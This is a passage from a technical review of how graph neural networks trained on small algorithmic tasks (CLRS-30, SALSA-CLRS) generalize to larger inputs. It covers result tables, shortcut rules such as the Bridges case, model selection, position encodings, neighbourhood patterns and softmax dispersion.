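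All training graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs with 4 to 16 nodes. The test graphs come from that family and two others, with 16, 80, 160, 800 or 1,600 nodes in each, so the tests on the other two families change the graph structure even at 16 nodes.

All three networks merge messages by taking a maximum. In GIN, a graph isomorphism network, each node sends its vector to its neighbours unchanged. PGN, the pointer graph network that had the best average score among the original CLRS-30 baselines, computes each message from both the sender and the receiver. RecGNN is the recurrent network of Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer. All three receive the encoded input again at every step, a feature called recall.

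The next table gives results on Erdős–Rényi graphs for networks trained without hints. Each cell shows node accuracy, then graph accuracy, except for eccentricity, which has only graph accuracy. All values are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Algorithm | Network | 16 nodes | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | GIN | 100.0 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 84.3 | 99.3 / 57.5 | 98.0 / 2.2 | 98.0 / 0.1 |
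| | PGN | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 88.7 | 99.5 / 54.9 | 99.0 / 0.2 | 98.9 / 0.0 |
| | RecGNN | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 87.9 | 99.5 / 55.8 | 99.3 / 4.6 | 99.2 / 0.4 |
| Depth-first search | GIN | 49.3 / 0.1 | 30.6 / 0.0 | 19.7 / 0.0 | 18.1 / 0.0 | 16.5 / 0.0 |
| | PGN | 74.2 / 18.4 | 41.2 / 0.0 | 29.9 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 0.0 | 25.8 / 0.0 |
| | RecGNN | 33.4 / 0.0 | 28.0 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 16.8 / 0.0 |
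| Dijkstra | GIN | 98.0 / 73.4 | 89.8 / 0.2 | 84.3 / 0.0 | 75.8 / 0.0 | 72.8 / 0.0 |
| | PGN | 99.6 / 94.6 | 98.6 / 37.8 | 97.2 / 5.2 | 94.1 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.0 |
| | RecGNN | 98.5 / 81.7 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 76.0 / 0.3 | 63.7 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 0.0 |
| Maximum spanning tree | GIN | 92.6 / 43.2 | 79.1 / 0.0 | 77.6 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 72.9 / 0.0 |
| | PGN | 97.3 / 79.2 | 89.1 / 2.0 | 84.6 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 0.0 |
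| | RecGNN | 94.2 / 56.8 | 70.7 / 0.6 | 66.6 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 | 56.0 / 0.0 |
| Maximal independent set | GIN | 82.2 / 6.2 | 81.6 / 0.0 | 80.8 / 0.0 | 83.6 / 0.0 | 80.8 / 0.0 |
| | PGN | 99.8 / 98.8 | 99.6 / 89.2 | 99.5 / 74.1 | 98.8 / 10.7 | 98.9 / 2.0 |
| | RecGNN | 93.6 / 56.1 | 90.0 / 5.5 | 90.1 / 0.8 | 87.9 / 0.0 | 88.2 / 0.0 |
| Eccentricity | GIN | – / 57.3 | – / 77.1 | – / 72.3 | – / 51.3 | – / 36.7 |
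| | PGN | – / 100.0 | – / 100.0 | – / 100.0 | – / 100.0 | – / 64.6 |
| | RecGNN | – / 75.8 | – / 80.5 | – / 75.0 | – / 72.7 | – / 63.0 |

In breadth-first search, PGN still gets 98.9% of the pointers right at 1,600 nodes, but with about 18 wrong pointers in an average graph, it solves practically no graph of that size completely. If errors were independent, its pointer accuracy would lead it to solve about 85% of graphs completely at 80 nodes, 45% at 160 and 0.03% at 800. It actually solves 88.7%, 54.9% and 0.2%, so the errors are spread over most of the large graphs.

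We can learn little about the effect of size from depth-first search, because the networks had mostly not learned it even at 16 nodes. At that size, PGN's graph accuracy was 18.4%, with a standard deviation of 37.7 points over five runs, which is only possible if one run did well and the others solved almost nothing. Graph accuracy still fell to 0.0% at 80 nodes.

Runs of the same network can also have similar accuracy at the training size but differ widely at larger sizes. On Dijkstra's algorithm, RecGNN's node accuracy was 98.5% at 16 nodes, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and 60.6% at 1,600 nodes, with a standard deviation of 27.7. A good score at 16 nodes therefore didn't show which runs would stay accurate at 1,600. RecGNN's decline on the weighted tasks shows that its earlier success at 1,000 times the training size didn't carry over to harder algorithms.

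PGN performed best of the three networks on most tasks. Its results on the other two families are below, again with node accuracy before graph accuracy.

| Algorithm | Family | 16 nodes | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Watts–Strogatz | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.5 / 13.1 | 88.7 / 0.1 | 75.9 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |
| | Delaunay | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.2 / 35.1 | 90.4 / 0.3 | 53.6 / 0.0 | 40.3 / 0.0 |
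| Depth-first search | Watts–Strogatz | 58.8 / 9.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 17.7 / 0.0 | 23.6 / 0.0 | 21.3 / 0.0 |
| | Delaunay | 72.7 / 13.9 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 38.2 / 0.0 | 35.8 / 0.0 | 35.4 / 0.0 |
| Dijkstra | Watts–Strogatz | 98.3 / 76.4 | 97.1 / 17.2 | 95.4 / 0.9 | 81.8 / 0.0 | 72.5 / 0.0 |
| | Delaunay | 99.5 / 93.0 | 97.6 / 19.2 | 92.4 / 0.1 | 62.7 / 0.0 | 51.0 / 0.0 |
| Maximum spanning tree | Watts–Strogatz | 96.8 / 73.2 | 82.5 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 0.0 |
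| | Delaunay | 97.4 / 78.8 | 85.2 / 0.6 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 68.7 / 0.0 | 66.8 / 0.0 |
| Maximal independent set | Watts–Strogatz | 99.8 / 98.1 | 99.4 / 84.4 | 98.8 / 58.3 | 95.8 / 4.6 | 93.3 / 0.5 |
| | Delaunay | 99.9 / 98.9 | 99.8 / 93.9 | 99.8 / 87.2 | 99.5 / 41.2 | 99.3 / 17.4 |
| Eccentricity | Watts–Strogatz | – / 100.0 | – / 93.8 | – / 100.0 | – / 25.6 | – / 5.2 |
| | Delaunay | – / 100.0 | – / 100.0 | – / 76.9 | – / 0.0 | – / 0.0 |

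Accuracy at large sizes depends heavily on the type of graph. On breadth-first search, PGN is perfect on both Erdős–Rényi and Delaunay graphs at 16 nodes, but at 1,600 nodes it scores 98.9% on Erdős–Rényi graphs and 40.3% on Delaunay graphs. The longest routes in a sparse random graph grow very slowly with its size, while those in a Delaunay graph grow roughly with the square root of the number of nodes, so two graphs with 1,600 nodes can need very different numbers of steps. For independent sets, the order is reversed, with the best results on Delaunay graphs.

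### Flat, gradual and collapsing curves

Accuracy holds steady most clearly as inputs grow on a much simpler task, picking the highest-priority item from a set. Mohsenvand used sets of at most 16 items to train a network that passes on only comparisons. Its accuracy stayed at 99.95% or higher for all ten seeds as the sets grew to 16,384 items.

Scores in an earlier paper also changed little with size, but the larger inputs may not have been harder. *Neural Bipartite Matching* (2020) describes neural networks trained to imitate the Ford–Fulkerson maximum-flow algorithm, used here to pair as many nodes as possible across two groups. With groups of 8 nodes in training, the most reliable versions scored at least 99.8% at one, two, four and eight times that size. A version with a weaker stopping rule scored 97% at the training size, 90% at twice the size and 100% at eight times. Each possible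 edge was present with probability one quarter. If the test graphs kept that probability, about 10% of nodes had no possible partner at the smallest size, but practically none at the largest, where almost every graph would allow a complete pairing.

PGN's node accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm declines gradually, from 99.6% to 92.2% as Erdős–Rényi graphs become 100 times larger. Graph accuracy falls much faster on the same test, from 94.6% at 16 nodes to 37.8% at 80 and 5.2% at 160. The decline would therefore seem gradual only to a user who needs most of the pointers, rather than the whole answer, to be correct.

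On Delaunay graphs, PGN computes eccentricity correctly for every graph at 16 and 80 nodes, for 76.9% at 160, and for none at 800. Its errors are also large, with a mean squared error of about 26,700 at 1,600 nodes, which corresponds to a typical error of around 160 steps. Minder and colleagues suggest that the task is hard partly because larger graphs require larger output numbers than any in training.

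On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the same network answers every eccentricity question correctly up to 800 nodes, 50 times the training size, but its accuracy drops to 64.6% at 1,600 nodes. The perfect results at smaller sizes did not predict this drop.

### Pair networks beyond 64 items

The two leading networks on CLRS-30 keep a vector for every pair of nodes, so testing them at these sizes takes a lot of computation. At 1,600 nodes, each layer would have to process about 4.1 billion combinations of a pair and a middle node. The available tests use much smaller inputs.

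Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on graphs of 16 nodes and tested it on Erdős–Rényi graphs of 160 nodes. The table compares its node accuracy at 160 nodes with its CLRS-30 scores at 64 nodes and with the results of the best SALSA-CLRS network trained without hints.

| Task | 64 nodes, with hints | 64 nodes, no hints | 160 nodes, with hints | 160 nodes, no hints | Best SALSA-CLRS network, 160 nodes |
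|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 75.1 | 26.4 | 60.6 | 29.9 |
| Dijkstra | 97.7 | 99.4 | 75.2 | 99.3 | 97.2 |
| Spanning tree (Prim) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 38.9 | 97.6 | 84.6 |

Without hints, FloydNet's accuracy on three of the four tasks barely changes between 64 and 160 nodes. With hints, it falls sharply on all but breadth-first search. The contrast is clearest on depth-first search, where the version with hints was perfect at 64 nodes but scored less than half as much as the version without hints at 160. Someone choosing between them based on the standard test would have picked the wrong version for larger graphs. The graphs at the two sizes may also differ in density, so size may not account for the whole change.

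Yu and colleagues extended their tests to 256 items and found that networks trained without hints generally performed better there too. But hints take up memory, so the networks with hints had only 8 layers, while those without had between 32 and 80. The difference in performance could come from the number of layers as well as from the hints.

Mohsenvand tested his general block, which had the highest average on CLRS-30, on longer routes. He ran versions trained on Bellman–Ford on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which is 63 roads from the source. Routes in the training graphs could be at most 15 roads long. After 71 loops, three versions trained from different seeds gave the correct previous town for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. All their mistakes were on towns at least 27 roads from the source.

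Running the general block for longer made its answers worse, as had happened in the maze experiments. Its three seeds reached their best scores of 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2% after 2, 3 and 19 loops, and had fallen to 23.2%, 10.8% and 54.0% after 80. This block has no recall, because it receives the input only once, at the start. The cold block, which rebuilds its state from the input and a set of yes-or-no results at every loop, was right on all 250 towns from loop 63 onwards, on all three seeds. The two blocks differ in several other ways, including a fixed rule for adding up route lengths in the cold block, so recall alone may not explain the gap. These results also come from a single, unusually stretched map, and a typical random graph with 250 nodes would have much shorter routes.

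On depth-first search, the general block's weakest task, the cold block was exact on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

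## What does a high score on larger inputs show?

A high score on larger inputs shows that a network gets most individual predictions right on the kind of large input in the test. It doesn't show that whole answers are right, or that the network would do well on other kinds of large input. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network that scored 98.69% at 64 nodes on one of the benchmark's graph tasks, but it solved seven of 1,000 specially built cases of the same task, where random guessing would have solved about 250.

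### Right nodes and right graphs

Mahdavi and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 graphs with 16 nodes each, then measured both node accuracy and graph accuracy on sets of 1,000 graphs with 32 nodes each. In the version closest to the original benchmark, each node has four neighbours in training and eight in the test. Other versions change only the size or only the number of neighbours.

On Bellman–Ford, node accuracy was 99.48% and graph accuracy was 84.93%. If each node had its own independent chance of being wrong, the share of fully correct graphs would be

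$$0.9948^{32} \approx 0.846$$

which almost matches the measured value. With the same node accuracy and independent errors, the network would solve about 72% of 64-node graphs but only 0.5% of 1,000-node graphs.

Errors can also cluster in some graphs. For strongly connected components, node accuracy was 94.45%. If errors were independent, 16% of graphs would be fully correct, but 65.57% were. The last column of the table gives the average number of wrong nodes among graphs with at least one error.

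| Task, 32 nodes | Node accuracy (%) | Graph accuracy (%) | Graph accuracy if errors were independent (%) | Wrong nodes per failed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.84 | 95.10 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.48 | 84.93 | 84.6 | 1.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 94.45 | 65.57 | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| Depth-first search | 74.63 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 8.1 |

When the network fails on a shortest-path graph, it usually gets one pointer wrong, compared with about five on a components graph. This is probably because all members of a component must point to the same node, so picking the wrong node makes many pointers wrong at once.

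Clustering raises graph accuracy at a given size, but graph accuracy can still fall as graphs grow. If each additional 32 nodes had the same 65.57% chance of containing no errors, the network would solve 43% of 64-node graphs and almost no 1,000-node graphs.

Node accuracy can also hide a decline when most nodes have the same label. In the maximal independent set task of SALSA-CLRS, the network marks which nodes belong to the set. As graphs grew from 16 to 800 nodes, GIN's node accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.6%, while its F1 score fell from 61.2% to 29.5%. Minder and colleagues therefore consider F1 more informative for this task and warn that node metrics "can be misleading".

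A pointer can even be right when the network has run the search incorrectly. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a network to predict when breadth-first search reaches each node. A fixed rule then turns those times into pointers, and it can pick the right neighbour even if the times are wrong. They therefore also report the largest distance $d$ from the source such that, at every distance up to $d$, the network predicts the right time for at least 95% of the nodes.

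### The Bridges test

A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of a graph in two. The original message-passing baseline scored 72.69% at finding bridges in graphs with 64 nodes. Mahdavi and colleagues combined a processor that passes messages between nodes with one that passes them between edges, and averaged their results at every step. This hybrid scored 98.69%, or 97.05% when they trained it with random position numbers.

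They then found that most of the bridges in the test graphs were in chains of nodes branching off a larger connected part. A simple rule finds such bridges: take any node with only one neighbour, mark its edge as a bridge, delete the node, and repeat. This removes each chain one node at a time, from its free end to the main part of the graph.

The rule fails on two triangles joined by a single edge. That edge is a bridge, but the rule can't start because every node has at least two neighbours. To recognise the bridge, a network has to determine whether any other route connects the edge's two ends, which can depend on edges far away.

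Random graphs almost never contain a bridge between two large parts. Suppose each pair of nodes in a 64-node graph has a 5% chance of being joined by an edge. On average, about eight nodes then have exactly one neighbour, and the edge to each of them is a bridge. But if the graph is split into two halves of 32 nodes, there are 1,024 possible edges between them, and the probability that exactly one is present is less than one in $10^{21}$. The probability that this happens for at least one possible split is still below 0.1%, so a test set of 32 such graphs would be very unlikely to include even one with a bridge between two halves.

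Mahdavi and colleagues deliberately built these cases by generating two random communities and joining them with one edge, which was therefore a bridge. They then made a second graph by adding another edge between the communities, so the first edge was no longer a bridge. To score on the pair, a network had to classify the first edge correctly in both graphs. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, but the hybrid succeeded on 0.7% (7 of 1,000).

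A score so far below chance means that the network wasn't guessing. It fails a pair whenever it gives the same answer for both graphs, so the result suggests that it hardly ever took the second edge into account. If each graph counted separately, a network that always answered "not a bridge" would be right on half the graphs, but under paired scoring it fails every pair. Mahdavi and colleagues don't identify the rule their network learned, but one that works only on chains would explain both the 98.69% and the 0.7%.

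The network's failure on the second test shows that it had not learned the algorithm, which finds bridges in any graph. This holds even if one considers the test unfair because the training graphs contained few if any bridges between large communities. That lack of examples would explain the failure, and it suggests that size isn't the only problem. The network could well make the same mistake on two small communities with 16 nodes in total.

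### Choosing among networks that are perfect at 16 nodes

People usually choose among trained networks by comparing their scores on a validation set from the same source as the training data. This works well in some image-classification benchmarks, where accuracy on new kinds of images rises roughly in line with accuracy on familiar ones. Mahdavi and colleagues found no such relationship on CLRS-30, where many networks that get nearly everything right on 16-node inputs differ widely in accuracy on 64-node inputs.

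They compared four processors on articulation points, the node equivalent of bridges. All four scored 100% on validation.

| Processor | 16 nodes (%) | 64 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between nodes | 100.00 | 88.92 |
| Messages between edges | 100.00 | 69.59 |
| Hybrid, simple average | 100.00 | 78.58 |
| Hybrid, learned weighting | 100.00 | 80.70 |

The standard validation set has only 32 graphs for this task, but adding more would not necessarily help. In the controlled experiments, the network for depth-first search scored 100.00% on a validation set of 1,000 graphs with 16 nodes each. On graphs with 32 nodes and the same number of neighbours per node, its node accuracy was 81.76% and its graph accuracy was 3.67%.

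The difference need not come from the architecture. On matrix chain order, Mahdavi and colleagues trained several copies of one network from the same starting weights. All of them reached about 99.5% at 16 items, but some scored around 60% at 64 and others around 80%. To see how the two accuracies were related, they took three trained networks and tested mixtures of each pair. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks, the mixtures are

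$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Along about half of one of the three paths, accuracy at 16 items and accuracy at 64 items moved in opposite directions. The pair of networks that differed most in accuracy at 64 items also had the smallest dip in accuracy at 16 items along the path between them. So networks that seem close together judging by accuracy at the training size can perform very differently on larger inputs.

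Validation scores can't show when to stop training either. On Bridges, accuracy at 64 nodes rose from around 30% to above 90% after validation accuracy was almost perfect. The original CLRS-30 baselines used the version with the best validation score, which on a task like Bridges could be an early one that does much worse on larger graphs. Mahdavi and colleagues instead kept the last of the versions that tied for the highest validation score. This helps when accuracy on larger inputs is still rising, but it doesn't help choose between two finished networks that are both perfect on validation.

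The option with the higher validation score can even do worse on larger inputs. Mahdavi and colleagues trained three of the original processors without hints and compared their average scores over all thirty tasks with those Veličković and colleagues had published for the same processors with hints. All three averaged higher with hints at 16 nodes but lower at 64. The message-passing network, for example, averaged 96.63% with hints and 93.83% without them at 16 nodes, but 51.02% with hints and 60.04% without them at 64.

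The same problem can occur even when a network reproduces every intermediate step correctly in training. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a network on breadth-first search 23 times, each with a different random seed. On long chains of densely connected groups, 17 of the trained networks got every pointer right. The other six didn't, although they had reproduced every intermediate step on all 6,000 training graphs.

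Choosing a model by its accuracy on somewhat larger inputs would be more informative, but it requires correct answers at those sizes, which the reference algorithm provides on a benchmark.

### Different rules that fit the same small inputs

Networks with perfect training scores can differ on larger inputs because more than one rule can fit the training data. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate this with trees, which are connected graphs without loops. A tree has only one route from the starting node to any other node. Breadth-first and depth-first search visit the nodes in different orders, but both must enter each node from the same neighbour, so their output pointers are identical. A network therefore can't learn which of the two searches is intended from trees alone, however many it is trained on.

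One extra edge can be enough to make breadth-first and depth-first search give different outputs. Suppose three nodes are all connected to one another and the search starts at node 1. Breadth-first search reaches nodes 2 and 3 directly, so both point to 1. Depth-first search goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, so node 3 points to 2.

The benchmark's training graphs are not trees, but they can lack other informative shapes. With 16 nodes and an edge probability of 0.5, a random graph has 60 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. With 64 nodes, the average is 1,008 and the standard deviation is about 22. The standard deviation therefore falls from 9% of the average to 2%, so a test on larger graphs from the same generator has less relative variation in edge count than a test on small ones.

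A small test set also limits what a high score shows. A network that fails on 9% of all graphs from the generator has about a 5% chance of solving all 32 graphs in a test set. Testing on more graphs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for kinds of graphs that the generator produces reasonably often.

All correct sorting algorithms return the same list, so a sorted output doesn't show that a network ran insertion sort, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) point out in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. This ambiguity doesn't matter for size generalization, because a network that had learned quicksort instead would still be right at every length. Size generalization suffers when a network learns a rule that matches the algorithm's answers on the training inputs but not on larger ones.

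More training data sometimes removes such rules. Mahdavi and colleagues increased the number of training examples per task from 1,000 to 100,000, all with 16 items, and the average score at 64 items rose from 60.93% to 69.23%. For a network that passes messages along the graph's own edges, the score on articulation points rose from 49.78% to about 89%. But its score on sorting fell from 48.73% to about 10% or less, so the extra short lists didn't lead it to a rule that works on long ones.

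The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Mohsenvand writes that small samples can determine an algorithm when they include the right cases. His results on strongly connected components support this, since most of the errors disappeared once he added small graphs on which his trained networks gave different answers. But searching for such graphs can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

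### The case for the benchmark, and later versions

Veličković and colleagues designed the test at 64 items to expose rules that merely fit the training data. They argue that computer scientists routinely check algorithms on corner cases, unusual inputs that a careless method would get wrong. Testing a network on larger inputs, or on corner cases missing from its training set, can likewise indicate how far it has learned the algorithm instead of "specific statistics of the training data". They add that people generally can't control which inputs a system will receive once it is in use. The experimenter can, however, choose how far a benchmark's test inputs lie from the training data.

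This argument is strongest when a network fails. For example, the 2022 message-passing network's score fell steeply between 16 and 64 items, which made it clear that the network had not learned most of the algorithms. A high score is weaker evidence, because the inputs in the standard test set are larger but not chosen to include corner cases. Those appear only if the random generator happens to produce them, which it almost never did in the Bridges task.

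Veličković and colleagues also recognised that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the underlying algorithm, and they included hints partly for this reason. But hints on 16-node graphs show only what the algorithm does on those graphs, so they can't fully make up for missing cases.

After the Bridges result, Mahdavi and colleagues called for test sets to become harder as networks improve. In their own tests on controlled graphs, they used more examples and a score for whole graphs, but they left out Bridges and articulation points. They wrote that those tasks would need complicated sampling to stop cheating solutions from succeeding.

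SALSA-CLRS responded to several of these criticisms in 2023. Minder and colleagues cite Mahdavi and colleagues as a reason for adding two more families of graphs, and they report graph accuracy for all six tasks. The six don't include Bridges, so the new families don't test for that shortcut. According to Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, the test sets also lack graphs that combine long routes with many neighbours per node.

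In version 2.0.1 of the original benchmark's software, Veličković and colleagues let users generate their own inputs. They also offer CLRS-Text, a version for language models. But the standard test is much the same, and the standard data still have their original sizes, with only 32 test graphs for Bridges.

The 2026 averages of about 97%, including the general block's, come from this standard kind of test. The general block made many errors on the map of 250 towns.

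## Why does accuracy fall as inputs grow?

A larger input changes several things at once, and a network trained on 16 items can depend on any of them. The position numbers lie closer together, nodes have more neighbours, each answer has more candidates, the best candidates differ by less, and the run takes more steps. Researchers have isolated these causes by changing one while holding others fixed, or by tracing errors inside trained networks. No single cause explains the fall on every task, but most have at least a partial remedy.

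### Position numbers

The benchmark's evenly spaced position numbers are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the test. The algorithms use only the order of these numbers, but when all inputs are the same size, a rule that uses their spacing works equally well. For example, a network could find the next element of a list by looking for a position number larger by 1/16. In a list of 64 elements, that rule picks the element four places ahead instead of the next one.

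Mahdavi and colleagues showed that changing the spacing of position numbers is enough to make a network fail. They trained a network on depth-first search until it was perfect on 16-node graphs, then tested it on the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs, with the edges among them. These subgraphs have the same size and edge probability as the training graphs, but their position numbers run from 0 to 15/64 instead of from 0 to 15/16. The network failed on them. Depth-first search depends heavily on positions because it always goes on to the unvisited neighbour with the smallest position number.

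To fix this, they trained with random position numbers, drawn between 0 and 1 and then sorted. With 16 nodes, about 99% of such draws place at least two neighbouring positions less than 1/64 apart, so the network trains on gaps as narrow as those in the test. Random positions slowed training, so they kept the evenly spaced numbers for each training graph with probability one half. The test graphs always had evenly spaced numbers. The table gives percentage scores at 64 items on the seven tasks for which they compared the two methods.

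| Task | Evenly spaced in training | Partly random in training |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 25.36 | 31.71 |
| Maximum subarray | 26.60 | 47.85 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.82 | 99.79 |
| Naïve string matching | 8.24 | 7.67 |
| Matrix chain order | 80.69 | 92.07 |
| Topological sort | 82.62 | 84.17 |
| Breadth-first search | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Mean | 60.47 | 66.18 |

Maximum subarray and matrix chain order account for about four fifths of the gain in the mean. Depth-first search rose by only six points and stayed below 32%, so spacing explains only part of its low score. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried the original transformer's position encoding, which represents each position by a vector of sine and cosine values. It averaged only 24.47%, probably because positions 17 to 64 get vectors that never occur in training.

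### More nodes and more neighbours

In the standard test, larger graphs also have more neighbours per node. Mahdavi and colleagues ran controlled experiments to separate the two changes. One experiment raises only the number of nodes, from 16 to 32. Another raises only the number of neighbours per node, from four to eight, in graphs of 32 nodes. A third raises both. Each cell of the table shows node accuracy, then graph accuracy, in percent.

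| Algorithm | More nodes | More neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 / 97.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.9 / 98.2 | 99.8 / 94.4 | 99.8 / 95.1 |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.6 / 87.5 | 99.4 / 83.0 | 99.5 / 84.9 |
| Depth-first search | 81.8 / 3.7 | 98.9 / 81.6 | 74.6 / 0.1 |
| Topological sort | 93.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 81.0 | 94.3 / 54.1 |
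| Strongly connected components | 94.2 / 64.4 | 96.2 / 75.6 | 94.5 / 65.6 |
| Prim | 95.3 / 53.2 | 85.7 / 4.5 | 87.0 / 6.7 |
| Kruskal | 61.7 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 0.0 | 49.8 / 0.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.5 / 0.0 | 52.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 |
| Mean | 87.9 / 50.8 | 86.9 / 57.8 | 84.8 / 45.2 |

Networks lose more accuracy on depth-first search, topological sort and strongly connected components when the graphs have more nodes. The textbook solutions to all three use depth-first search, in which each step depends on everything visited before. Doubling the number of nodes also halves the spacing between position numbers, which may cause part of the loss.

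Accuracy on Prim, Kruskal and Floyd–Warshall falls more with extra neighbours. For Prim and Kruskal, which build spanning trees, a likely reason is that the network must reject more edges. A spanning tree of 32 nodes has 31 edges. With four neighbours per node, the graph has 64 edges and the network must reject 33. With eight, it has 128 edges and the network must reject 97.

On average, adding neighbours lowers node accuracy slightly more than adding nodes does, but adding nodes lowers graph accuracy more. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the networks tested on extra neighbours were trained on 32-node graphs, while those tested on extra nodes were trained on 16-node graphs.

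### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

The effect of extra neighbours fits a more general explanation. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) argues that networks fail on large graphs when the surroundings of a typical node differ from those in small graphs. After $d$ rounds of message passing, a node has information only from nodes at most $d$ steps away. The paper calls this information the node's $d$-pattern. If all nodes start identical, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those has.

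Training on small graphs determines the network's output only for the patterns that occur in those graphs. Suppose the task is to count a graph's edges. One solution with zero training error adds up every node's number of neighbours and halves the total, which works for graphs of any size. Another solution with zero training error does the same for nodes with up to $N$ neighbours, where $N$ is the most neighbours any node has in the training graphs, but uses a different number for nodes with more.

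Yehudai and colleagues prove that such a bad solution exists for any task that has one numerical answer per graph and that a $d$-layer network can solve at all sizes, provided every large graph contains at least one node whose $d$-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Under these conditions, some network with at most $d+3$ layers makes no errors on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on the large ones.

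The theorem doesn't establish which solution training will find, so a separate experiment tested this. A fixed network with random weights labelled random graphs, which guaranteed that a solution correct at every size existed. A second network of the same type was then trained on graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3. It matched the labels almost perfectly on new graphs of that size.

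Accuracy can fall when nodes in larger graphs have more neighbours than nodes in the training graphs. Yehudai and colleagues tested networks on graphs of up to 150 nodes. The error grew with graph size when the edge probability stayed at 0.3, but was much smaller when they lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant. In a further test, all graphs had 100 nodes and the edge probability varied from 0.05 to 0.5. The error was smallest at 0.15, where nodes have about as many neighbours as in training. These networks add up the messages from all of a node's neighbours, so twice as many neighbours give roughly twice the total. Most neural algorithmic reasoners take the maximum instead, which doesn't grow like this, so the effect may be weaker for them.

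Mahdavi and colleagues object that the account explains little about algorithms, because a network that runs for many steps combines information from the whole graph. In a 16-node graph with edge probability 0.5, more than 99% of node pairs are at most two steps apart. Each node's pattern soon reflects the entire graph, so every larger graph contains new patterns. The theorem's condition therefore holds both for breadth-first search, which their network solved almost perfectly on larger graphs, and for depth-first search, which it did not, so the condition can't explain the difference in performance.

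Yehudai and colleagues suggest a remedy that uses large graphs without their answers. Before the main training, the network learns to predict a summary of each node's surroundings in both small and large graphs. On seven datasets of molecules and social networks, this raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%, compared with 70.0% on small graphs. It is still unclear which properties of a graph matter most. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists this as an open question and mentions a proposed explanation for biological graphs that involves the average length of their cycles. Nobody has established that explanation for other kinds of graph.

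### Training graphs that are too deep

Training examples can also teach the wrong rule because they are too hard for the network. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers decide which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. In their simplified transformer, each layer can join three stretches of path, so $L$ layers can cover paths of up to $3^L$ edges. They prove that suitable weights give the right answer on every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ edges apart, but that a network with non-negative weights must fail on some graph where the greatest distance between connected nodes is $3^L+1$.

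A network can fail even on inputs within this limit. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on sparse random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks got every pair of nodes right on almost all new graphs of the same kind, but on almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in such a chain has nine edges, which is exactly the limit of $3^2$.

The failure was caused by training graphs that exceeded the limit. A two-layer network can't follow edges far enough to recognise that two nodes ten steps apart are connected. It can still reduce its training error on such pairs with a cruder rule that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues prove, for the simplified transformer, that training strengthens this rule when many graphs exceed the limit and suppresses it when the graphs stay within it. Both simplified and ordinary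 transformers learned the correct method when the graphs that exceeded the limit were removed from the training data. All the graphs in the chain experiment had 20 nodes, so the number of nodes did not cause that failure. But the result suggests that adding larger graphs to the training set could do harm if the network takes too few steps to solve them.

### Softmax dispersion

Transformers and several neural algorithmic reasoners, including FloydNet, merge information with a softmax. This function turns a list of scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into weights that add up to 1:

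$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j/\theta)}$$

The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The output is the weighted average of the items' vectors. To pick out one item, such as the nearest neighbour or the smallest number, the network has to give it nearly all the weight.

Suppose that the right item scores 5 points more than every other item, and that the temperature is 1. Its weight is then

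$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

which is 0.91 among 16 items, 0.70 among 64 and 0.13 among 1,024. The right item still has the highest score by the same margin, but the many small weights on the other items now add up to 0.87. Most of the output therefore comes from wrong items. This loss of focus is called dispersion.

If the right item leads every other by a margin $\Delta$, keeping its weight at $w$ or more requires

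$$\frac{\Delta}{\theta} \ \ge\ \log(n-1) + \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

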